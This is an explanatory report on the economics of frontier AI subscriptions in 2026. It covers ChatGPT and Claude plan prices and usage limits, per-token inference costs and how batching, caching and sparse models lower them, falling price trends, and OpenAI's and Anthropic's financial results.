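# The economics of AI subscriptions: what frontier models cost to run, who pays, and what users control

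## What does a subscriber to an AI model pay for?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. The models answer questions, write text and code, and carry out long office tasks. Some customers pay a fixed monthly fee for use up to stated limits (a flat plan), and others pay in proportion to what they use (metered pricing). Free versions are also available. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

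Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) write in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that subscriptions are the main way consumers and small businesses pay for AI. But they roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in only about 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so most of it comes from customers who pay by use.

This report covers frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. In late 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A provider creates such a model through training, a very large computation that sets the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The provider pays for training before it earns any revenue from the model. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the provider pays for it with every use.

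### A chat question and an hour of coding

Providers measure use in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 60-word question and a 300-word answer take about 80 input tokens and 400 output tokens. The total is somewhat higher in practice, because many models write out some reasoning before the answer.

Now suppose the same user asks an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself in many steps, to fix a faulty program. The agent opens files, changes them, runs tests and reads the error messages. At each step, the model has to process the record of the job so far again. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps in an hour, with an average record of 50,000 tokens, and writes 1,000 new tokens per step. In that hour, it reads 5 million tokens and writes 100,000. These are round numbers for illustration, and real sessions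 vary a great deal. On these assumptions, the hour of coding uses about ten thousand times as many tokens as the chat question, and nearly all of them come from rereading.

Developers pay per token to use a model through its API, the interface that lets other software call it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* reports that the API price for Claude Opus 5.5, a model one step below Fable, is $4 per million tokens read (input) and $20 per million written (output). At those rates, the chat question costs less than one cent and the hour of coding costs $22.

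Discounts lower that second figure, because providers charge less for text their machines have just processed (a cache read), and an agent's rereading is largely of such text. In October 2026, Anthropic halved the cache-read price of its cheaper Sonnet 5.5 model, and *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the saving at around 20% on most agentic work. For halving that price to save 20%, cache reads must have made up about 40% of the bill, so rereading was a large part of what agent users paid even at the earlier discounted rate.

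A frontier model does a long run of arithmetic on expensive chips for every token, and the provider pays for those chips. A subscriber who does ten times as much work with the model therefore costs roughly ten times as much to serve, but pays the same fee on a flat plan. Conventional software costs its developer much less per use. A word processor runs on the customer's own machine and electricity, so the ten-millionth document costs the developer nothing. Programs that run on a company's servers do cost something per use, but saving a file or looking up a record takes so little computing that the expense per user is tiny.

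### Plans and prices in December 2026

The free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT has allowed unlimited text messages since August 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT*). It still limits features that take more computing, such as image generation, file uploads and data analysis. The cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go, mostly adds higher limits on these features. Advertising is meant to cover part of the cost of both versions. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced plans to test ads in them and promised to keep its more expensive plans ad-free.

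The two companies' price lists look much alike above the Go tier. The ChatGPT prices below come from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and business price list, except for the price of Go. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026) gives that as $8 in the United States, and *ChatGPT Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* still had the same figure in November.

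Anthropic gives the price of Claude Pro on its support site, and its *What is the Max plan?* covers Max. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* gives the price of Ultra. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a record of Anthropic's price page from August 2026, lists the team prices and the yearly rate for Pro, and nocode.mba's *Claude Pricing 2026* had the same figures in October.

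| Type of plan | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 |
| Low-cost | Go: $8 | none |
| Standard | Plus: $20 | Pro: $20, or $17 if paid yearly |
| Heavy use | Pro: $100, $200 or $500 | Max: $100; Ultra: $200 |
| Business, standard seat | $25, or $20 if paid yearly | $25, or $20 if paid yearly |
| Business, premium seat | $125, or $100 if paid yearly | $125, or $100 if paid yearly |

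*US prices per month, before tax; business prices are per user.*

In January 2026, the most expensive ChatGPT plan for individuals cost $200 a month. OpenAI exceeded that price in September 2026 with its $500 plan, which includes a faster mode for its strongest models. Similar price ranges are common across the industry. *AI Pricing Cheat Sheet* (Abdullahi, 2026) compared 17 services in June, including Google's Gemini, and described a range from free tiers to plans above $200.

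Business plans charge by the seat, meaning for each person with an account. Besides the models, a company gets central billing and spending controls. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not train on a business customer's data unless the customer agrees, while individual subscribers have to opt out to keep their data from being used for training.

Anthropic's Enterprise plan, for large organisations, costs $20 a seat plus usage at API rates, according to ChangeRadar. The seat fee covers access and administration, and the customer pays separately for every token.

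API prices differ much more than monthly fees do. Anthropic charges half as much for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5.5, according to nocode.mba: $2 for a million tokens of input and $10 for a million of output. EconoTimes reported that Google's introductory rates for Gemini 4 Argon would rise on December 1 to $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. In September, a request with 272,000 input tokens cost $2.72 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $1.09 on Opus 5.5, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Anthropic affiche son nouveau Claude Opus 5.5 à 4 dollars le million* (2026). Astra's input rate was therefore $10 per million tokens, two and a half times the Opus rate.

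The fee is a round number that customers recognise, and the provider adjusts how much use it includes. Two companies' $20 plans may therefore include very different amounts of use.

### Access, under limits

A subscriber pays for a usage allowance. Anthropic applies two limits to most of its paid Claude plans, one that resets every five hours and one that resets every week. Max includes five times as much usage as Pro in both periods. Ultra includes ten times as much as Pro per week and, for verified accounts, has no five-hour limit. Pro costs $20, Max $100 and Ultra $200, so the fees rise in proportion to the weekly allowance and heavy users get no volume discount on it. Anthropic's plan table gives the allowances as multiples of Pro, not in tokens, so it is hard for customers to work out the price of a particular job in advance.

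Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, the strongest model, while Pro subscribers can use it only by buying extra credits. Max and Ultra now also include monthly API credits of $100 and $200 respectively, equal to the whole subscription fee. Anthropic designed these API credits for people who build their own agents and applications, so a subscriber who only chats has little use for them.

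How long an allowance lasts depends on the work. OpenAI's list of factors includes the model, the amount of text it has to process, the reasoning, the use of tools and the speed setting. Its Fast mode uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, and Ultrafast, for the strongest models, at 8 times. A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for the reset or switch to another model. Some products also let subscribers buy credits to continue, so they pay for further use by the amount used, on top of the flat fee.

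The coding example helps explain why providers take these measures. At the full API price, an hour of such coding would cost more than a month of Claude Pro. The API price includes Anthropic's margin, so it isn't what the hour costs Anthropic, but no provider could offer unlimited use of that kind for $20 a month.

The provider can also change the terms. Anthropic reserves the right to alter prices and plans at its discretion and to add further weekly or monthly caps, and it states, "We don't guarantee uninterrupted service." OpenAI says more mildly that limits on Plus may vary with "system conditions", and its *What is ChatGPT FAQ* explains that limits can change to keep performance stable. *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that it would halve the usage on its $200 plan. OpenAI later cancelled the cut.

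A subscriber does not buy any particular model. OpenAI advises Plus customers to check the app's menu for the models their account currently offers, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* says the Go plan does not include older models such as GPT-4o.

Subscribers to these plans send text or files to a model and receive its output, but they don't get a copy of the model. Its parameters stay on computers that the provider owns or rents. Some other developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run (open-weight models), but a ChatGPT or Claude subscription gives no such right. Subscribers who cancel normally keep access to the paid plan until the end of the billing period.

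Subscriptions and API access are usually sold separately. Neither ChatGPT Plus nor Claude Pro covers API use, so a programmer who pays $20 a month and then connects their own tool to the API also pays for the tokens it uses.

### Three kinds of profit

Whether the fees cover the provider's costs depends on which costs you count. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 40 on serving its customers, mostly on computing for inference, and 80 on research, including training its next model. Its revenue exceeds the cost of serving customers by 60 but falls 20 short of the two costs combined.

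Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all running costs, including research. A firm that spends $40 on serving customers and $80 on research for every $100 of revenue has a gross margin of 60% and an operating loss of $20. At the same proportions, for each subscriber who pays $20 a month, the firm spends $8 on answering that subscriber's requests and $16 on research, a total of $24.

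Both figures depend on how much customers use the service. At current usage, a gross margin of 60% means that the firm gains from each average customer it adds, and it would break even at revenue of about 133 if research stayed at 80. If the same customers all subscribed to flat plans and doubled their use, with no change in fees or in the cost per token, serving them would cost 80. The gross margin would fall to 20% and the operating loss would grow to 60.

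Net profit or loss also accounts for financing items and tax. If the firm also paid 5 in interest, its net loss would be 25. If it had instead gained 30 on shares it held in another company, it would report a net profit of 10 before tax, with the same customers and operating loss.

Operating and net results can differ greatly in young companies with complicated financing. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). Anthropic also reported an operating profit in 2026. Both can be true because a net loss can include financing items that don't affect whether customers cover the cost of running the business.

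## What does it cost to run a frontier model, and how does that set its price?

Most of the cost of answering a request is chip time. Whether a provider rents AI chips or buys them and spreads the price over their working life, each chip has an hourly cost. The chip cost per token is that hourly cost divided by the number of tokens the chip processes in an hour. The number of tokens per hour varies enormously with the size of the model, whether it is processing input or generating output, the length of the text, and how many other customers share the machine.

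OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models or the speed of their machines, so the example below uses assumed figures. The model has 100 billion active parameters, the number it uses for any one token. The chip costs $3 an hour and carries out 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) operations a second.

### One request, step by step

A user pastes in a 1,000-token text and asks for a summary. The model first processes the prompt. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 200 billion in this example. The whole prompt takes 200 trillion operations, which is half a second of work for one chip. The chip can process all 1,000 tokens at once because it already has the full text, so its arithmetic speed determines how long this step takes.

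Writing the answer is slower because the model produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from its memory again for every token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a theoretical model of these costs based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory. If each parameter takes up one byte, fetching 100 billion of them takes 30 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes half a millisecond. A chip serving a single user would therefore spend about 98% of its time waiting for memory and produce 33 tokens a second. If the chip costs $3 an hour, those tokens would cost about $25 per million.

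(A model of this size doesn't fit into one H100, so providers split it across several. The answer then arrives faster but occupies more chips, and the chips lose some time exchanging results, so the cost per token doesn't improve.)

Providers reduce the memory problem by batching, which means answering many users at once on the same machine. Once the chip has fetched the parameters, it can use them for everyone's next token. Ten users can each get a token in the same 30 milliseconds, and the cost falls to about $2.50 per million tokens. In Erdil's simplest case, the best batch size is the one at which the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads, which here is about 60 users. A smaller batch leaves the provider paying for idle arithmetic units, while a larger one makes every user wait longer without saving the provider any more money.

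*Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a benchmark page from the AI chip research firm SemiAnalysis, shows that the cost per token falls as a machine handles more requests at once. The benchmark runs Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. A million tokens cost $0.71 with about 27 requests running at once, $0.33 with 167, and less than $0.06 with about 1,200. These figures average over input and output tokens, and the test requests contain eight times as much input as output.

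Batching helps less when conversations are long. To avoid processing the whole text again for each new token, the model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV (key-value) cache. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of it for each token it generates for that user. Erdil calculates the size of this cache for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters that stores about 360 kilobytes per token. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 36 gigabytes per user, against 244 gigabytes for the model itself. With more than seven such users, the chips spend longer reading caches than reading the model. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and a larger batch doesn't lower that cost.

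Model designers can shrink the store. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, needs about 60 kilobytes per token, so its long conversations cost roughly a sixth as much to read. Providers can still charge more for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company doubles its input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens.

### Why output costs more than input

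A model uses most of a chip's arithmetic capacity when it reads a prompt but leaves much of it idle when it writes, even when requests are batched well. Erdil estimates that writing short answers uses a fifth to a third as much of that capacity as reading prompts, so an output token should cost 3 to 5 times as much as an input token.

Actual list prices are close to that. OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for input on their strongest models. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post based on a price index of 1,752 AI products, gives an average ratio of 3.74.

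Input can still make up most of an agent's bill, because of all the rereading.

### Fast answers and idle machines

A provider can make answers faster by putting fewer users on each machine, but this raises each user's share of the machine's cost. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 system and found a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens at 50 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists $2.10 for the same model and type of machine at 200 tokens a second. The tests date from different months and may not count tokens the same way, but those differences can't explain much of a more than tenfold gap.

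Customers also pay more for speed, though the multiples are smaller. OpenAI's API price list, *Flagship models*, lists the Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 Astra at 3 times the standard rate through February 2027 and 6 times from March.

Idle hours matter as much as small batches. A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and those chips cost the same when they sit idle. If a chip in the running example has work for only half the day, its input tokens cost $0.83 per million instead of $0.42. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a paper on estimating serving costs, therefore includes the machine's load in its cost formula. It cites an earlier test in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, and it finds the steepest savings at even lighter loads. A small company that rents chips for its own staff can therefore pay much more per token than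 a provider with millions of users, even on identical hardware.

Providers try to keep their machines busy when demand is low. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. DeepSeek moves machines to research and training at night, when fewer people use its chatbot.

### The cost of a million tokens

In the running example, at 200 billion operations per input token, the chip processes 2,000 input tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. At $3 an hour, a million input tokens cost about $0.42.

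If a chip generates 300 output tokens a second across all the users it serves, it produces 1.08 million an hour, at a cost of about $2.80 per million. Nine users would be enough to reach this speed if reading the parameters from memory were the only limit. A real machine needs more users because it also has to read their stored conversations and pass data between chips.

The $3 is somewhat high. Erdil uses $2 for an H100, and SemiAnalysis puts the cost to a large owner at $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $2.31 for the much faster GB300. The output speed is the weakest assumption, but we can check it against the real speeds DeepSeek has published.

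### DeepSeek opens its books

In early 2025, DeepSeek released figures for one day of its online service. Its V3 and R1 models, which have 37 billion active parameters, ran on H800 chips, a version of the H100. The Decoder reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours. DeepSeek says a machine with eight chips can process 73,700 input tokens or generate 14,800 output tokens a second.

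At $2 per chip-hour, such a machine costs $16 an hour. Input then costs $0.06 per million tokens and output $0.30. Multiplying those costs by the day's tokens gives about $87,100. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives DeepSeek's reported total as $87,072, so the published numbers agree closely.

These figures also improve the estimate in the running example. DeepSeek's input speed includes cached text, which made up 56.3% of the total. Excluding cached text, each chip processed about 4,000 input tokens a second and generated 1,850 output tokens a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters does 2.7 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's, so as a rough guess, each chip would process 1,500 input tokens a second and generate 680 output tokens a second. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $0.56 per million input tokens and $1.22 per million output tokens.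 The speeds assumed earlier were too low for output and slightly too high for input.

| | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, assumed speeds | $0.42 | $2.80 |
| Running example, DeepSeek's speeds scaled to its size | $0.56 | $1.22 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, 2025 (input partly cached) | $0.06 | $0.30 |
| API price, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| API price, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |

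*The first three rows are estimates of chip costs, and the last two are what customers pay before discounts.*

DeepSeek also calculated that it would have earned $562,027 for the day if it had sold every token at R1's prices. That is 545% more than the chips cost, or a gross margin of about 85%.

The margin is theoretical. DeepSeek called its actual revenue "substantially lower" because most of its services were free or cheaper than R1 and it gave discounts at night, as Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported. The costs also leave out staff, research and model training. I would put more weight on the cost per token than on the margin, because it comes from a service with real traffic. It shows that a large and capable model could cost well under a dollar per million tokens to run, even on chips from 2023.

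### How providers cut the cost

Caching saves the most for agents. If the start of a prompt is already in the cache, the provider can reload the stored results instead of recomputing them. On GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a lower price of $0.20, a fortieth of the normal rate. Storing the results takes up memory, so OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep them for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours.

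The hour of coding described earlier, in which an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 100,000, would cost $44 on GPT-6.2 Astra without caching. If 95% of the input came from the cache and the agent paid the 30-minute storage rate for the rest, the hour would cost $8.40: $1.90 for the cached text, $2.50 for the new text and $4 for the output. Output's share of the bill would rise from less than a tenth to nearly half.

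Many models have a sparse design, called a mixture of experts, that uses only a small part of their parameters for each token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528* describes a typical model with 671 billion parameters. It uses 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends the token to 8 of 256 blocks called experts. This takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a conventional (dense) model of the same size needs.

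The saving on memory is smaller. The provider has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded, since any token may be sent to any expert. Different users' tokens also go to different experts. If experts were chosen at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use nearly two thirds of them, and a batch of 200 would use almost all. A sparse model therefore suits a provider with many users, who can share the cost of storing and reading all the parameters. Someone who runs it alone still has to buy enough memory to hold them all.

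Smaller models cost less to run. Erdil estimates that, in efficient setups, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters costs $0.27 per million tokens and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion costs $1.31. OpenAI's prices have a similar spread, with GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of the price of Astra. Sending easy requests to a small model is probably the simplest way for a customer to save money, as long as the small model gets them right.

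Two other methods can make a model cheaper or faster to run without replacing it with a different one. Engineers can store each parameter with fewer bits, so the chip has less data to fetch. In Erdil's calculations, going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the cost of Llama 3 70B from $0.70 per million tokens to $0.37, and going to 4 bits cuts it to $0.23. Rounding the parameters too coarsely can make a model worse, however. In the second method, speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. Erdil finds that this roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama at a similar cost per token.

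Better software also makes existing chips more productive. Shan and colleagues measured about a 1.7-times gain in tokens per unit of power on Nvidia's B200 chips in the first six weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release. Performance on AMD's chips improved more than a hundredfold in a month, but the model barely ran on them at first.

Together, these methods have made agent work very cheap. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on a B300 chip at about $0.011 per million tokens in a test with long, many-step tasks. At that rate, the 5.1 million tokens in the hour of coding would cost about six cents. A provider would spend more in practice because its machines don't always run at full capacity.

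### From cost to price

The strongest models sell for far more than the running example costs. Their price is $8 for input, 19 times the estimated cost, and $40 for output, 14 times the estimated cost. These ratios don't measure OpenAI's or Anthropic's profit, because their models may well have several times as many active parameters as the example. A model with 500 billion active parameters would cost about five times as much to run. Idle capacity and long conversations also add to the cost.

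One estimate suggests that the gap between price and cost is nevertheless large. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, by 许, reports that SemiAnalysis analysts put Anthropic's gross margin on API sales at 85% or more in a July 2026 discussion. If that margin also held for Fable 5.2 at its current price, serving the model would cost at most $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The model in the running example would cost that much with two to three times as many active parameters, so the estimate is plausible, but it is still a guess from outside the company.

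Cost sets a minimum price, and competition limits how much more a provider can charge. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so customers can easily switch to a cheaper host. Erdil compared market prices for two Llama 3 models with the cost of renting the chips, and the prices appeared to be less than twice the cost. In the price index mentioned above, open models were 81% cheaper than closed ones on equivalent platforms.

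Only a few companies sell frontier models, and they seem to watch each other closely. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, and both replaced models that cost $10 and $50. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two companies with different models and different chips are unlikely to have arrived at these matching prices from their costs alone.

### The same ability gets cheaper every year

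The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price per token of a model that reached a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 did better on the same questions for $0.12 per million tokens.

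The fastest price declines were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) corrected for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole test. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value at the time, that cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on science questions and 12 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5, but it rests on so few models that the data are also consistent with a slight increase.

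These declines are much smaller than Epoch AI's, and I think they are the better guide for customers, who pay for the whole answer.

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the price decline. Open-weight models should sell at close to cost, so a faster fall in prices across all models suggests that margins are shrinking. For the science questions, they split the total 5.3-fold decline into factors of 3.2 from better algorithms, 1.4 from cheaper hardware and about 1.15 from competition. "Algorithms" here includes better training data and sparse designs. On the mathematics test, competition accounts for a factor of about 2.5, so part of that decline came from providers' margins and can't go on forever.

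Later work is consistent with this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still bases its estimate of efficiency gains mainly on the factor of 3.2, but notes that other measures give much faster progress. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Because the models in each class also improved as prices fell, these halving times understate how much cheaper a fixed level of ability has become.

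Newer models can also reach the same result with less text. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an example from Epoch AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

### Why users spend more anyway

Customers can now get 2023-level AI for almost nothing, but most move on to newer models and harder tasks, which use more tokens.

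Suppose a task uses 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs $1. Over the next few years, the price falls tenfold to $1 per million, but the user hands the job to an agent that plans, tests and corrects its own work, using 3 million tokens. The task now costs $3, three times as much as before, even though the provider has become ten times as efficient per token.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the test, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software engineering. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test could match what a $1 model had done about three months earlier, so a user who can wait a few months may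 save most of the money.

Reasoning is one source of the extra tokens. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%, and its average reasoning grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question. At R1's output price of $2.19 per million tokens, the average cost of that reasoning rose from less than 3 cents to about 5 cents per question, even though the price per token stayed the same.

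The same text can use more tokens on a newer model. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* cites a note from Anthropic that its models from Claude 4.7 onwards split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones did. With that increase, a 20% cut in the price per token would still leave the text costing about 4% more.

Agents add the most to the cost. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies of a model that each take on part of the job. A thousand subagents each doing the hour of coding from the earlier example would cost $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, even with caching.

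Some companies already spend on that scale. In the July discussion that 许 reported, the analysts said that coding brings in more than 70% of the leading labs' API revenue and that the top 1% of companies spend about $100,000 per employee on AI each year. One of them mocked firms that forbid sales staff to write emails with the best models. A 400-token email costs less than two cents on Fable 5.2, so the rule saves almost nothing.

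## Why does OpenAI lose money while Anthropic reports an operating profit?

OpenAI spends more on research, which includes training its next models, than it receives from customers. In 2025, it took in $13.07 billion and spent $19.18 billion on research. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 and exceeded its running costs in the second quarter, leaving an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

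OpenAI's loss in that quarter was roughly twenty times Anthropic's, though neither company was profitable by the autumn.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) contains figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Zitron is a harsh critic of the AI industry, but the Financial Times verified the documents.

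| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn | $1.00 |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn | $0.57 |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | $1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn | $0.12 |
| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn | $1.60 |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of serving customers. Subtracting it from revenue leaves $5.57 billion for 2025, a gross margin of about 43%, up from 28% the year before.

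Research accounts for most of OpenAI's loss. It made up 56% of all spending in 2025 and cost more than the company's total revenue. Without it, OpenAI would still have lost about $1.7 billion, because sales, marketing and administration together cost more than the $5.57 billion left after serving customers. With the same gross margin and the same spending on research, sales, marketing and administration, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion in revenue to break even, nearly five times what it had.

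OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total costs. OpenAI counted $10.59 billion of that as research, and Zitron believes this mostly paid for training. It counted another $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Computing was thus the main expense in both building and running models.

### Faster growth, larger losses

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. It rose to about $10 billion in the third. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The adjusted loss excludes some expenses, mainly pay in shares.

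OpenAI's adjusted operating margin (operating result divided by revenue) improved from -150% in the second quarter to -109% in the third. That means its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

Adding OpenAI's loss to its revenue gives adjusted costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, so OpenAI spent about $1.24 more for each extra dollar it took in. The margin improved because that was less than OpenAI spent per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, but the loss can't shrink in dollars until the figure falls below $1.

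The growth came largely from business customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI had also cut the prices of its newest models to attract these customers.

### Anthropic's one profitable quarter

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The accounts, published in a document called an S-1, at first covered the six months to June. Anthropic added the third quarter a week later.

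Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of $693 million. Its $974 million profit in the second quarter did not make up for its loss in the first.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
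| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | -$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | -$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating result | -$0.6bn | +$2.2bn | +$2.5bn |

*The first-quarter figures below revenue are differences between published totals for longer periods.*

Most of the quarterly figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the S-1. The adjusted results for the last two quarters come from 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

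Anthropic defines compute efficiency as revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. In the last quarter of 2025 the ratio was 0.69, so revenue didn't cover that spending. By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio had tripled. From the first to the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose by $6.8 billion while compute spending rose by only $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, compute spending rose by 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, and the ratio fell.

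A discount on computing may have raised Anthropic's second-quarter profit. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, but it paid a reduced rate in May and June while moving onto the machines, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift, which cites SpaceX's S-1. Two months at the full rate would have cost $2.5 billion, so a 39% discount would equal the entire $974 million profit. But Anthropic may not have had the full capacity yet, in which case the lower price reflected what it received. Accounting rules also often spread an initial discount over the whole contract, which would make the effect on one quarter much smaller. The discount is a reason not to treat the second quarter as typical, but it doesn't prove that the profit wasn't real.

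### Computers at short notice

Anthropic normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). In the third quarter, demand was higher than expected, and the company had to find more machines quickly.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the loss. The company paid $5.0 billion for compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also booked a non-cash expense of $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations.

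If the short-term machines cost 13% more than the same capacity under a long contract, the premium alone would be about $570 million, as large as the whole operating loss. If they cost 50% more, the premium would be $1.7 billion. Anthropic expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, but it has to pay for much of that capacity even if its customers leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) discusses this risk.

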